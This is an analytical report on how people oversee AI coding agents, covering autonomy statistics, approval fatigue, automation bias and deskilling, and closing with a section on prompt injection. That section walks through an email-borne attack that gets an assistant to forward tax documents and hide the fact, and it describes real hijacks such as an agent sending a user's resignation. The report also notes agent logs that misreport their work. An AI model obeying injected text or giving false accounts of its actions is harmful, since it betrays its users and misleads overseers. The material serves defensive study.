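A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

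It then dipped. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

The rise in turn length was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models can't fully explain it, and that users were probably also learning to trust the agent with bigger tasks. This inference is reasonable, but even a purely technical improvement could look fairly smooth, because people don't all switch to a new model on the day it appears. Turn length is also a crude measure of freedom, because a faster model needs less time for the same work.

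### Are experienced users still watching?

Anthropic compared users by how many sessions they had behind them:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Users who approve every action rarely need to interrupt an agent because they can refuse the next permission prompt, but users who have turned the prompts off must interrupt to stop it. Anthropic therefore thinks that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong.

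There are other explanations. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been comfortable with auto-approve from the start, in which case the figures overstate how much any one person changes. Manual approval was also the default, so new users started with it even if they preferred auto-approve.

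The interruption rate could rise without anyone paying closer attention. If a user interrupts about once per hour of the agent's work, and their turns grow from three minutes to six, the share of turns they interrupt rises from about 5% to 10%. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more of their input.

The reasons for interrupting support Anthropic's reading only in part. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns into groups, of which these were the most common:

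| Why people interrupted | Share | Why the agent stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
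| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

Corrections suggest that a user is supervising the agent, but stopping it because it is slow or has finished the job does not. The groups also don't separate users who prevented serious damage from those who remembered a detail late.

Even experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted. The study doesn't show whether they were watching and satisfied or weren't watching at all. It also can't show whether people intervened at the right moments, because it has no record of when someone should have stepped in.

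*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent dataset, gives a better idea of how people supervise agents. It contains almost 18,000 sessions from January to September 2026, collected from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. But they pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure once it had finished. A language model judged which messages were pushback, and in a test it agreed with human labels 79% of the time. The 46% is therefore imprecise, but it is so far above 5% that people clearly objected much more often after a turn than during it.

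Many of the interruptions also came before the agent had changed anything. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the last tool call was the one Claude Code makes when it has finished a plan, although such calls were only 0.1% of all tool calls. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) similarly reports that users rejected 39% of the plans they saw but only 3% of permission prompts. The 3% rate may partly reflect approval fatigue, and most prompts concern harmless commands.

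According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an earlier interview study identified four ways developers oversee agents: setting limits beforehand, planning with them, watching them work and reviewing their work afterwards. Anthropic's figures on approvals and interruptions mostly don't capture this later review. The evidence as a whole suggests that users stay involved as they approve fewer individual steps, but that much of their involvement comes before or after the agent's work.

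### Does the agent ask when it should?

People can supervise an agent less closely if it stops on its own when it is unsure. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that the model can recognise its own uncertainty to some extent.

Anthropic cautions that some of the questions may be unnecessary or badly timed. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before it edits anything, also affect the count. About a third of the stops were for test results, diagnostic information or missing credentials, and in many of those the agent may have stopped because it couldn't continue, not out of caution.

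Baumann and colleagues, by contrast, found that Claude Code asked for clarification less often than users interrupted it, in only about 3% of turns. Their sample is unusual, since about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool, and the two studies may also count questions differently. It is unclear whether Claude Code asks more often than people interrupt until someone applies one definition to both sets of data.

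### Most actions are reversible, but the hardest tasks get the least attention

In the API data, about 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. About 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The human-involvement figures are upper bounds on the involvement visible in Anthropic's data, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. But Anthropic's customers may have people who check the work later, which the data would not show.

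The 0.8% is a share of single actions, not of whole tasks, and amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, about a third of 50-call tasks would include at least one. The distribution is almost certainly uneven, because an agent that answers customers may send emails all day, while one that edits code in a sandbox may never do anything irreversible.

People were less involved in more complex work. They were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

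Claude also rated the risk and the autonomy of each action from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the ratings over groups of similar actions. Few groups scored high on both. Deploying fixes to live web applications, the last step in repairing the web shop's discount bug, averaged 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy. The ratings are rough. For example, autonomous cryptocurrency trading averaged 2.2 for risk, less than giving out fire safety information. Anthropic can't tell whether the trades were real, and it believes many of the riskiest actions took place in security tests.

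### The "deployment overhang"

Anthropic concludes that there is a significant "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites the smooth rise in turn length and its own employees' experience. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is fairly good evidence that the agent had become more useful with less help, but it isn't direct evidence of an overhang, because the agent was improving over those months and employees may have given it about as much freedom as it could handle at each point.

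Anthropic mentions an estimate by METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes, but Anthropic warns that the two figures aren't comparable, so the gap between them doesn't measure unused ability. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) measures an agent's ability by how long a person would need for a task, whereas the length of a turn is the time the agent runs.

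Converting agent time into human time can eliminate the gap. The Perplexity study's ratio of agent time to estimated human time was 26 minutes to 269. At that ratio, 42 minutes of agent work would correspond to about seven hours of human work. This is only an illustration, because the ratio comes from another product and different tasks.

METR's five-hour figure is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, in a test where failure has no consequences. Few people would leave an agent alone with their company's code at that success rate. A 45-second turn may also have nothing to do with trust, because many requests are small.

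OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May 2026, 25.6% of sampled individual Codex users had made at least one request that a language model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. OpenAI treats these estimates as directional, and the figure doesn't show how often users made such requests. Still, a sizeable minority were already handing over tasks that would take a person a working day or more, which makes a large overhang less likely for them.

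To test the claim properly, researchers would have to give similar users agents with different amounts of freedom for the same tasks and compare the results, including any damage the agents caused.

### What changed later in 2026

Anthropic's auto-approve figures predate 14 August 2026, when auto mode became Claude Code's default on most individual and team plans. Many people had already stopped approving each step. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

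Other vendors have also moved toward automated review. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor made it the default for new users, and that only about 7% of chats in that mode interrupt the user at all. At OpenAI, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often with an automatic reviewer than with manual approval. In April, most of OpenAI's own use of the Codex desktop app, measured by the amount of text processed, already ran with the automatic reviewer.

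Developers are also leaving more of the coding to agents. In the SWE-chat data, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% by September. Users interrupted and pushed back at fairly stable rates, so they don't seem to have stopped checking. People step in less with asynchronous agents. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Nadi, 2026) found no human intervention in 58% of 7,581 pull requests written by GitHub's Copilot agent. Some of those developers may have read the code and found nothing to change, and others may not have looked.

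The biggest change is that some people now run several agents at once. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, measured this among Codex users in one week of June 2026. About two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two agents at once, compared with 10.7% of users within OpenAI. Another 28.6% of OpenAI users ran five or more at once at some point. The median OpenAI employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours a day, but at the 99th percentile the total was about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents working 24 hours a day.

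OpenAI's staff have unlimited use of the product and know it unusually well, so they are a poor guide to the typical company. The same is true of Anthropic's staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools that show what the agents are doing and by monitoring agents in groups.

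At that ratio, nobody can watch every agent closely, so the heaviest users no longer fit the February picture of a user who follows one agent and steps in. Better tools may help people keep track of their agents without giving them more control. *ParallelPilot* (Hosn, 2026) tested a planning and monitoring display for parallel coding agents with 16 participants. They completed 63% more short tasks and supervised one more agent at peak, but they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents.

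*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. Two-thirds of the answers mentioned reliable work, and 59% mentioned firm limits, visible actions or changes that people can undo. One developer wanted to decide what an agent could access, change, delete or deploy without having to supervise each action.

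## Can people still catch an agent's mistakes?

People catch some of an agent's mistakes, but they miss many even when checking is their only job. In an experiment this year, experienced users judged an agent's finished answers and caught only about half of the wrong ones. A clearer display of the agent's work made them more confident but didn't help them catch more errors. This matters because heavy users do most of their checking before and after the agent works.

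### The irony of automation

The problem is much older than language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described it in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where automatic systems had taken over routine control and people stayed on to deal with faults. The better such a system works, the less often its operator has to act, so the operator is out of practice and poorly informed when a fault occurs. Handling a fault also tends to take more skill than normal operation does.

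Skills and knowledge fade when people don't use them. Operators of an automated plant also lose track of what it is doing. Those who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for that. Watching the controls is a poor substitute for running the plant, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

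Checking the system's decisions is harder still. A company automates a decision because a computer can decide faster or better than a person, and then asks a person to check the computer's work. Bainbridge calls this check "an impossible task". The operator can't follow each decision and can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automatic systems may require the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

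A plant operator may have only minutes or seconds to respond to a failure, but a developer can hold an agent's pull request until they understand it. The developer can therefore make up for missing information by reading, although this uses up some of the time the agent saved. Reading one pull request won't restore a lost skill, however, and review comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible.

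### Why a person can look and still miss the error

An overseer first needs situation awareness, which means noticing and understanding what matters about the current situation. Suppose a developer returns to the web shop's discount bug after an agent has worked on it for an hour. The tests pass, but the developer doesn't know that the agent tried another fix first and left part of it in the code, so they have no reason to look for the leftover code.

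Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed a clear case in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. A participant ordering pizza through an agent added garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the shopping cart when there were only two.

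Approval fatigue, by contrast, comes from repetition. Most permission prompts concern harmless commands, and users accepted 93% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A developer who has just approved forty commands to run tests may also approve the next command, which would delete orders from the live database. Gomes and McPeak describe the same problem at Cursor. Both companies have an interest in this diagnosis because they offer automatic reviewers that replace most of these prompts, but independent critics of the industry agree with it.

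Fewer approval prompts should reduce approval fatigue. They would do much less to reduce automation bias, because a person who believes a false log will approve the action even when prompts are rare.

### Testing whether a better display helps

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent from Microsoft Research that works in a web browser. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft Research, and several helped build the agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

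In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once: adding a pizza to a shopping cart, listing all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and working out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and inspect every step. In the runs that finished in time and without technical errors, the person and the agent together got the pizza task wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipe task in five of ten and the aquarium task in ten of twelve.

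In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. The information was usually in the log, but participants found the log long and repetitive, especially when they came back to it after doing something else.

The second study tested three shorter displays, which the researchers made by hand. One was a flowchart of the agent's actions, and another was a written summary with links to screenshots. The third, called a specification, listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions, such as that a museum visitor would bring no guests.

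| | Flowchart | Summary with links | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right answers judged correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per answer | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |

Each display came with different tasks, so easier tasks may explain some of the differences. The participants' reasons are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and one wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A flowchart can show that an agent visited sensible websites in a sensible order, but it can easily hide that the agent misread one.

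The third study was a controlled comparison with 12 new participants and an agent running on GPT-5. Each participant judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, with about five minutes for each. Participants had the ordinary log and screenshots for four of the answers. For the other four, the researchers added the specification, linked each item to the relevant part of the log, highlighted the evidence, and marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted.

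| Result | Ordinary log | Log with specification |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when catching an error (out of 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when missing an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

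Based on counts calculated from the paper's percentages and averages, participants caught the same number of errors with the new display as without it. Accuracy was slightly higher with the display because people accepted two correct answers that they rejected when they had only the ordinary log.

People who caught an error did so about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but this could be chance because there were so few participants. The largest effect was the rise in confidence among people who missed an error, and it only just reached statistical significance.

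The way the researchers filled in the specification may explain this false confidence. They relied on the agent's own log, so if it wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display repeated the mistake as a green tick. A separate program that checked each requirement against the original website might help more, but the study didn't test one.

Twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate improvement. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't do this in everyday life, so ordinary users may well catch fewer than half of such errors.

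### Shortcuts that experienced developers take

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They tended to give it small tasks and check the results, but they found checking tiring. An agent fixing one problem might change code elsewhere, so they felt they had to reread everything. One spent "quite a bit of time" on a font size change because the code was unfamiliar.

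The developers had found four shortcuts for checking an agent's work. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Many skimmed the code, the agent's reasons or its summary of changes for anything odd. When they didn't know the subject, they tended to trust the agent. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

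Tests are probably the best of these shortcuts because they don't depend on the reviewer's attention, but they can only catch mistakes in what they cover. METR found that code written by an agent working alone can pass a project's tests and still not be ready to merge. One of the developers would stop reading code altogether if people took full responsibility for the tests, which would shift the work of checking to the tests.

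Relying on the plan is riskier. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) also found that developers concentrate their supervision on planning, partly to have less to do later. But one developer in the study called agents "great at executing, but pretty bad at preserving product direction over time". If an agent drifts from its plan, a good plan is weak evidence that the finished code is good.

Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the hardest shortcut to defend, because the reviewer is least able to notice a mistake there. One developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed. This check helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

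Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody can read everything. This seems fair, and some developers did adjust their effort to the stakes. One approved every line of serious code, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. But interviews can't show how many bugs the shortcuts let through. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review and 12 about losing their understanding of their own code.

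### Do people still learn what they need to know?

A developer who ships code in an unfamiliar language could learn the language by doing so, and would then be better at reviewing code in it next time. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether AI help interferes with that learning. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the work in a fellowship programme there.

One experiment tested 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio as fast as they could. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if asked. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, worth 27 points, without AI.

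The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower than the group without it. The paper calls this a 17% difference, but it is about 15 percentage points, which matches the rough averages of 50% and 65% that the news site The Decoder read from the paper's chart. The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on reading code. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four people in the other group didn't.

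People seem to have learned partly from their mistakes. The typical participant ran into three errors without AI and one with it. Several of the errors that were more common without AI forced people to understand how Trio works.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
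|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

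People who had the assistant write everything were quickest, and those who asked about concepts and then wrote the code themselves took only a few minutes longer. But these groups are tiny, and people chose how to work. Those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or capable, so the table doesn't show that asking for explanations raises scores. Access to the assistant was randomly assigned, which supports the main finding that access reduced what people learned.

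The experiment covered one library, lasted one hour, and used people whose jobs didn't depend on learning Trio. It also tested a chatbot rather than an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect a bigger loss with agents because they require less of the user, which is plausible but untested. The experiment measured whether people acquire a skill, so it doesn't show that experts lose skills through disuse, as Bainbridge's operators did. Bainbridge did foresee a connection between the two problems, noting a concern that plants were relying on former manual operators whose skills the next generation might never gain.

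### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects these problems, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more than its overseer can follow, so the overseer relies on shortcuts and gets less practice at the underlying work. The overseer then becomes worse at spotting errors and depends on the agent even more.

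Approvals from tired users could also create a feedback loop. If AI developers treat approval as a sign of success and train on it, they will reward confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve without careful checking. Later models would then be harder to oversee, even though nobody intended this.

This is a position paper, not an experiment, and the evidence is much stronger for some links in the argument than for others:

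| Link | Evidence from agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Volume: there is too much to read | Participants' complaints about Magentic-UI's log; Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews | Research on mental overload |
| Speed: agents act faster than people can check | Little direct measurement | Bainbridge's argument about automatic control |
| Poor interfaces: displays don't expose errors | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies | Research on explanations from earlier AI systems |
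| Loss of skill: overseers get worse at the work | Developers' own reports | Studies of older automation and chatbots, including Shen and Tamkin's |

Loss of skill is the step in the deskilling argument with the least evidence from studies of agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a chatbot, but this doesn't show that developers become worse reviewers. To settle the question, researchers would need to test the same overseers over months and compare them with a group that does more of the work by hand. Reviewing code also gives people practice at reading it, so some skills may decline less than others.

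The agent studies aren't fully independent either, because Passi is an author of both the position paper and the interview study. He also co-wrote *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and warns that an agent's small mistake can spread through many systems.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. The difference is real, but developers are also adapting by moving towards planning and testing. Nobody has measured whether this catches enough errors.

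### How much friction is useful?

Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, without approving every action. In a sentence quoted by the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, it says that rules requiring such approval "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Mitchell and colleagues appear to disagree, since they want developers of agents to add friction on purpose.

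One proposal is to let an agent work freely within set limits and then present a batch of related changes for review, rather than add more permission prompts. This is close to what Anthropic wants. Users seem to want it too, since 11 of the 21 people in the *Hedwig* survey preferred check-ins at key milestones. The proposal adds friction at the few decisions that matter, where a reviewer might have to record a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind.

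Anthropic and Mitchell and colleagues disagree about what keeps a person able to intervene. Anthropic emphasises better monitoring tools and models that stop to ask when they are unsure. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because people lose the ability to intervene unless their employer maintains it. They want regular work without AI, breaks, rotation between tasks, and reviewers who don't benefit from approving the result. These measures would use up some of the time that agents save. Shen and Tamkin's results support their argument for beginners, but for experts the evidence in favour of regular practice still comes mostly from older automation.

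Most of these measures are untested with agents, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike systems that make them think harder. A company could measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes by planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many they find. If they found 11 of 20, the company would know that its review catches roughly half of errors like those. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it, so planted errors would have to be rare. Someone would also have to remove any that the reviewers missed. Mitchell and colleagues point out that records of what each reviewer missed could also be used to judge staff.

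### Showing the consequences before approval

Even an alert and skilled person can approve a bad action if its consequences aren't visible. *From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, March 2026) proposes that agents should simulate several possible futures and show them to the user before the user commits to one.

Their example is a trip with a connecting flight. Today an agent might suggest a cheap itinerary with a one-hour connection and ask for a yes or no. With simulation, the user would see that this itinerary has a 30% risk of delay and that a later flight costs $50 more but avoids the risk. Another option might go through an airport the user hadn't considered. The user could then choose between outcomes instead of approving or rejecting a single suggestion.

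The designer has to decide how far ahead to look, how many alternatives to show and how much detail to include. Increasing any of these gives the user more to read, which was the original problem. The forecasts may also be wrong, because a language model predicting the results of its own plan can invent details or be too optimistic. He and Lim ran no experiment. The false confidence in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study is a good reason to run one, since a neat forecast could mislead people as a green tick might.

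The idea looks most promising where software can calculate the consequences without relying on the model's guess. For example, before deleting the web shop's test orders, an agent could run the command on a copy of the database. If it then showed that 12,000 real orders would disappear, even a tired developer would probably notice.

### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the system's output. They must also be able to intervene, and to disregard, override or reverse what the system has done. A person who clicks "approve" without understanding the action would not meet that standard.

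The duty doesn't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duty also depends on a system's purpose. An agent that screens job applicants would generally count as high-risk, but one that fixes a web shop's checkout page normally would not.

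Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether people can realistically do it at every decision. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect the legal duty to conflict with the shortcuts developers use to keep up. Companies with high-risk systems have at least a year to test whether their overseers can find errors and, if not, to give them less to review or more time.

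## How do attackers exploit agents?

Most attackers exploit an agent by putting instructions in text it will read, which is called prompt injection. The agent can already reach the victim's files and accounts, so the attacker only has to redirect it and doesn't need to steal a password or break into a computer. Prompt injection works much less often on the best current models than on those of 2024, but no model has resisted it completely in large tests.

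### Why a model can mistake a document for an order

Before each step, the software around a language model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier tool calls into a single text, and the model predicts what comes next. An instruction from the user and a sentence on a web page that looks like an instruction therefore arrive in the same form. Companies train models to give the user's instructions priority, which makes attacks fail more often. But the model still has to infer from the text which instructions to follow, and it can get this wrong.

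Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he explains that he named it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Suppose a web shop inserts customers' search text directly into a database command. An attacker can type part of a command into the search box, and the database will run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the search text separately, so that the database never treats it as a command.

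Language models have no equivalent, which is why David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the NCSC in December 2025, he prefers to compare an agent to a "confused deputy". This is a program with special privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable".

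In one example, a recruitment system asks a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the system hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker's text reaches the model through a document, web page or message. In a direct attack, the attacker talks to the agent, for instance by chatting with a shop's customer service agent.

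### From a planted email to a leaked file

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of an assistant that leaks tax documents. Step by step, the attack would go roughly like this:

1. The attacker sends the victim an email. It contains a passage meant for the assistant, asking it to forward the victim's tax documents to the attacker's address.
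2. The victim asks the assistant to go through the unread emails and summarise the main points.
3. The assistant opens the emails with a tool call. Their full text enters its context window, so the attacker's passage now sits alongside the victim's request.
4. The model chooses its next tool call. If it takes the passage for an instruction, it finds the tax documents and emails them to the attacker.
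5. The assistant goes back to the summary, which may not mention the email it sent.

The mail program works correctly throughout the attack. It receives valid requests from an assistant that the victim has authorised to read and send email, and nothing in those requests shows that they are part of a theft.

The victim could find the stolen documents in the sent folder or the agent's log, but many people read only the final answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore generally counts an attack as successful only if the final answer hides it. In one of its test scenarios, a fake marketing email gets an assistant to mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, and the user misses the deadline.

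### What a data thief needs

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. He calls the combination the "lethal trifecta". Each part is also a large part of what makes an agent useful:

| Condition | Why people want it | Email assistant | Agent fixing the web shop's discount bug |
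|---|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | An agent can't work on files it can't read | Reads the inbox and stored documents | Reads the shop's code, and perhaps its passwords |
| Exposure to untrusted content | Most work involves reading what other people wrote | Anyone can send an email | Any customer can file a bug report |
| A way to send data out | An agent has to deliver its work and look things up | Sends replies | Opens web pages and pull requests |

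Removing any one of the three conditions prevents this kind of theft, but an email assistant that can't read messages from strangers, or can't send any, is much less useful. The third condition is also hard to remove completely. A request for a web page can carry information to whoever runs the site, so an agent can leak data without sending a message.

People can create the combination without noticing. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting tools to a model, lets users mix tools from different makers. One tool might read private files and another might open web pages. Each could be reasonably safe alone, and neither maker knows what the user will combine it with. Willison advises these users to avoid the combination entirely.

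The three conditions apply only to data theft. An attacker who wants an agent to delete files or transfer money doesn't need it to reveal anything. The agent only has to read the attacker's text and have permission to take that action.

This makes the move away from permission prompts riskier. In the email example, a prompt before sending would show the victim an unfamiliar address and an attached tax return. Without one, the assistant could send the documents before the victim looks at the screen, and if the agent is asynchronous, nobody may be looking. Approval fatigue makes the prompt a weak safeguard, but the prompt still gives the victim a chance to stop the theft. Willison's running list of posts about the trifecta includes one on Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default in Claude Code.

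Vague instructions add to the risk. OpenAI advises against telling an agent to review one's emails and take whatever action is needed, because hidden text can more easily influence an agent that has wide latitude. But tasks that let the agent decide what to do also save the user the most effort.

### Attacks on real products

Researchers have repeatedly shown that prompt injection works on products people use. Willison lists 14 cases between April 2023 and February 2025, including attacks on ChatGPT, Slack, GitHub Copilot Chat and Anthropic's Claude app. He adds three more from the weeks before his article appeared in June 2025. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, but usually by blocking the route the data left by. The model could still treat text in a document as an instruction, so a researcher who found another route could get data out again.

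Three cases from 2025 show how much depends on what the agent has permission to do:

| Product | Where the attacker's text was | Permission that mattered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's MCP server, which connects agents to GitHub | A public issue, which anyone can file | Reading private projects and opening pull requests | Private data could leave through a pull request |
| Antigravity, Google's coding tool | A web page posing as a technical guide | Reading the developer's files and opening websites | The agent collected passwords and code and sent them to a malicious site |
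| ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser | An email in the user's inbox | Sending email | The agent sent the user's resignation to their chief executive |

The GitHub case needed only one tool, because GitHub's server met all three of Willison's conditions by itself. In the Antigravity case, which Willison describes from a report by the security company PromptArmor, the text hidden on the page was too small for a person to notice.

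In the Atlas case, which involved no theft, the user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent resigned for them instead. OpenAI found this weakness using its own automated attacker, a model trained to look for such flaws, then retrained the agent and strengthened the safeguards around it. OpenAI says the attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps.

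All three were demonstrations, so the victims lost nothing. They are strong evidence that the attacks were possible, but they don't show how often criminals use them. Victims' reports would be an unreliable measure too, because the agent's answer looks ordinary when an attack is well hidden.

### Measuring both usefulness and security

An agent can resist every attack by refusing every task, so a security test also has to measure whether the agent still does its job. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark that measures both.

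AgentDojo simulates four settings: an office with email and a calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has a set of ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and attacker goals, such as sending money to a stranger. AgentDojo pairs every task with every goal in the same setting, and each pair is a security test. The bank, for instance, has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which makes 144 tests. The four settings together have 97 tasks and 629 security tests.

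AgentDojo gives each agent three scores:

- **Benign utility** is the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of security tests in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing harmful.
- **Targeted attack success rate** is the share of security tests in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

A program computes the scores by checking what changed in the simulated inbox or bank account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

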